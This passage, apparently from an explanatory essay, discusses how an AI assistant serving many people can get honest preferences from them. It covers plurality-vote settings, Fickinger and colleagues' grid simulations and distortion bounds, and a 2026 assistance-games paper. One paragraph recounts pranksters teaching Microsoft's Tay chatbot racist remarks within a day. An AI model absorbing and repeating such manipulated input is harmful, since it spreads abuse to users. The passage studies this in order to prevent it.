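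The operators of the public assistant could use this idea by letting citizens choose settings for a personal version and counting those choices as ballots in a plurality vote on the shared version. If the 20 all chose full answers for themselves, the shared assistant would answer in full instead of refusing, and each of them would gain 0.4. But each would lose 0.6 on her own version by giving up the caution she prefers. They would therefore choose honestly if they cared at least two thirds as much about their own version as about the shared one.

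Personal settings may not show a citizen's worries about other people's safety, though, and someone who rarely uses her own version could misreport and lose almost nothing. Fickinger and colleagues simulated people and an AI system moving around a small grid, and found that a strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. But the fear of consequences can also stop people from expressing honest opinions that their employers dislike, so a penalty deters lying only if honesty is penalized less.

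Even honest actions may reveal too little. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the system let people take turns and carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose the options from best to worst, which reveals their full rankings. With *m* options, the distortion is at most of order √(*m* log *m*), close to the best possible for rules that use only rankings. This bound assumes that everyone's utilities have the same total, as an earlier version of the paper states.

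Later theory has made more progress on the case of a single human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that sees a person's actions but not her preferences, which may change from round to round. It measures how much the pair lose because the assistant does not know those preferences. The model has no second person with conflicting preferences, so she cannot gain an advantage over someone else by misleading the assistant.
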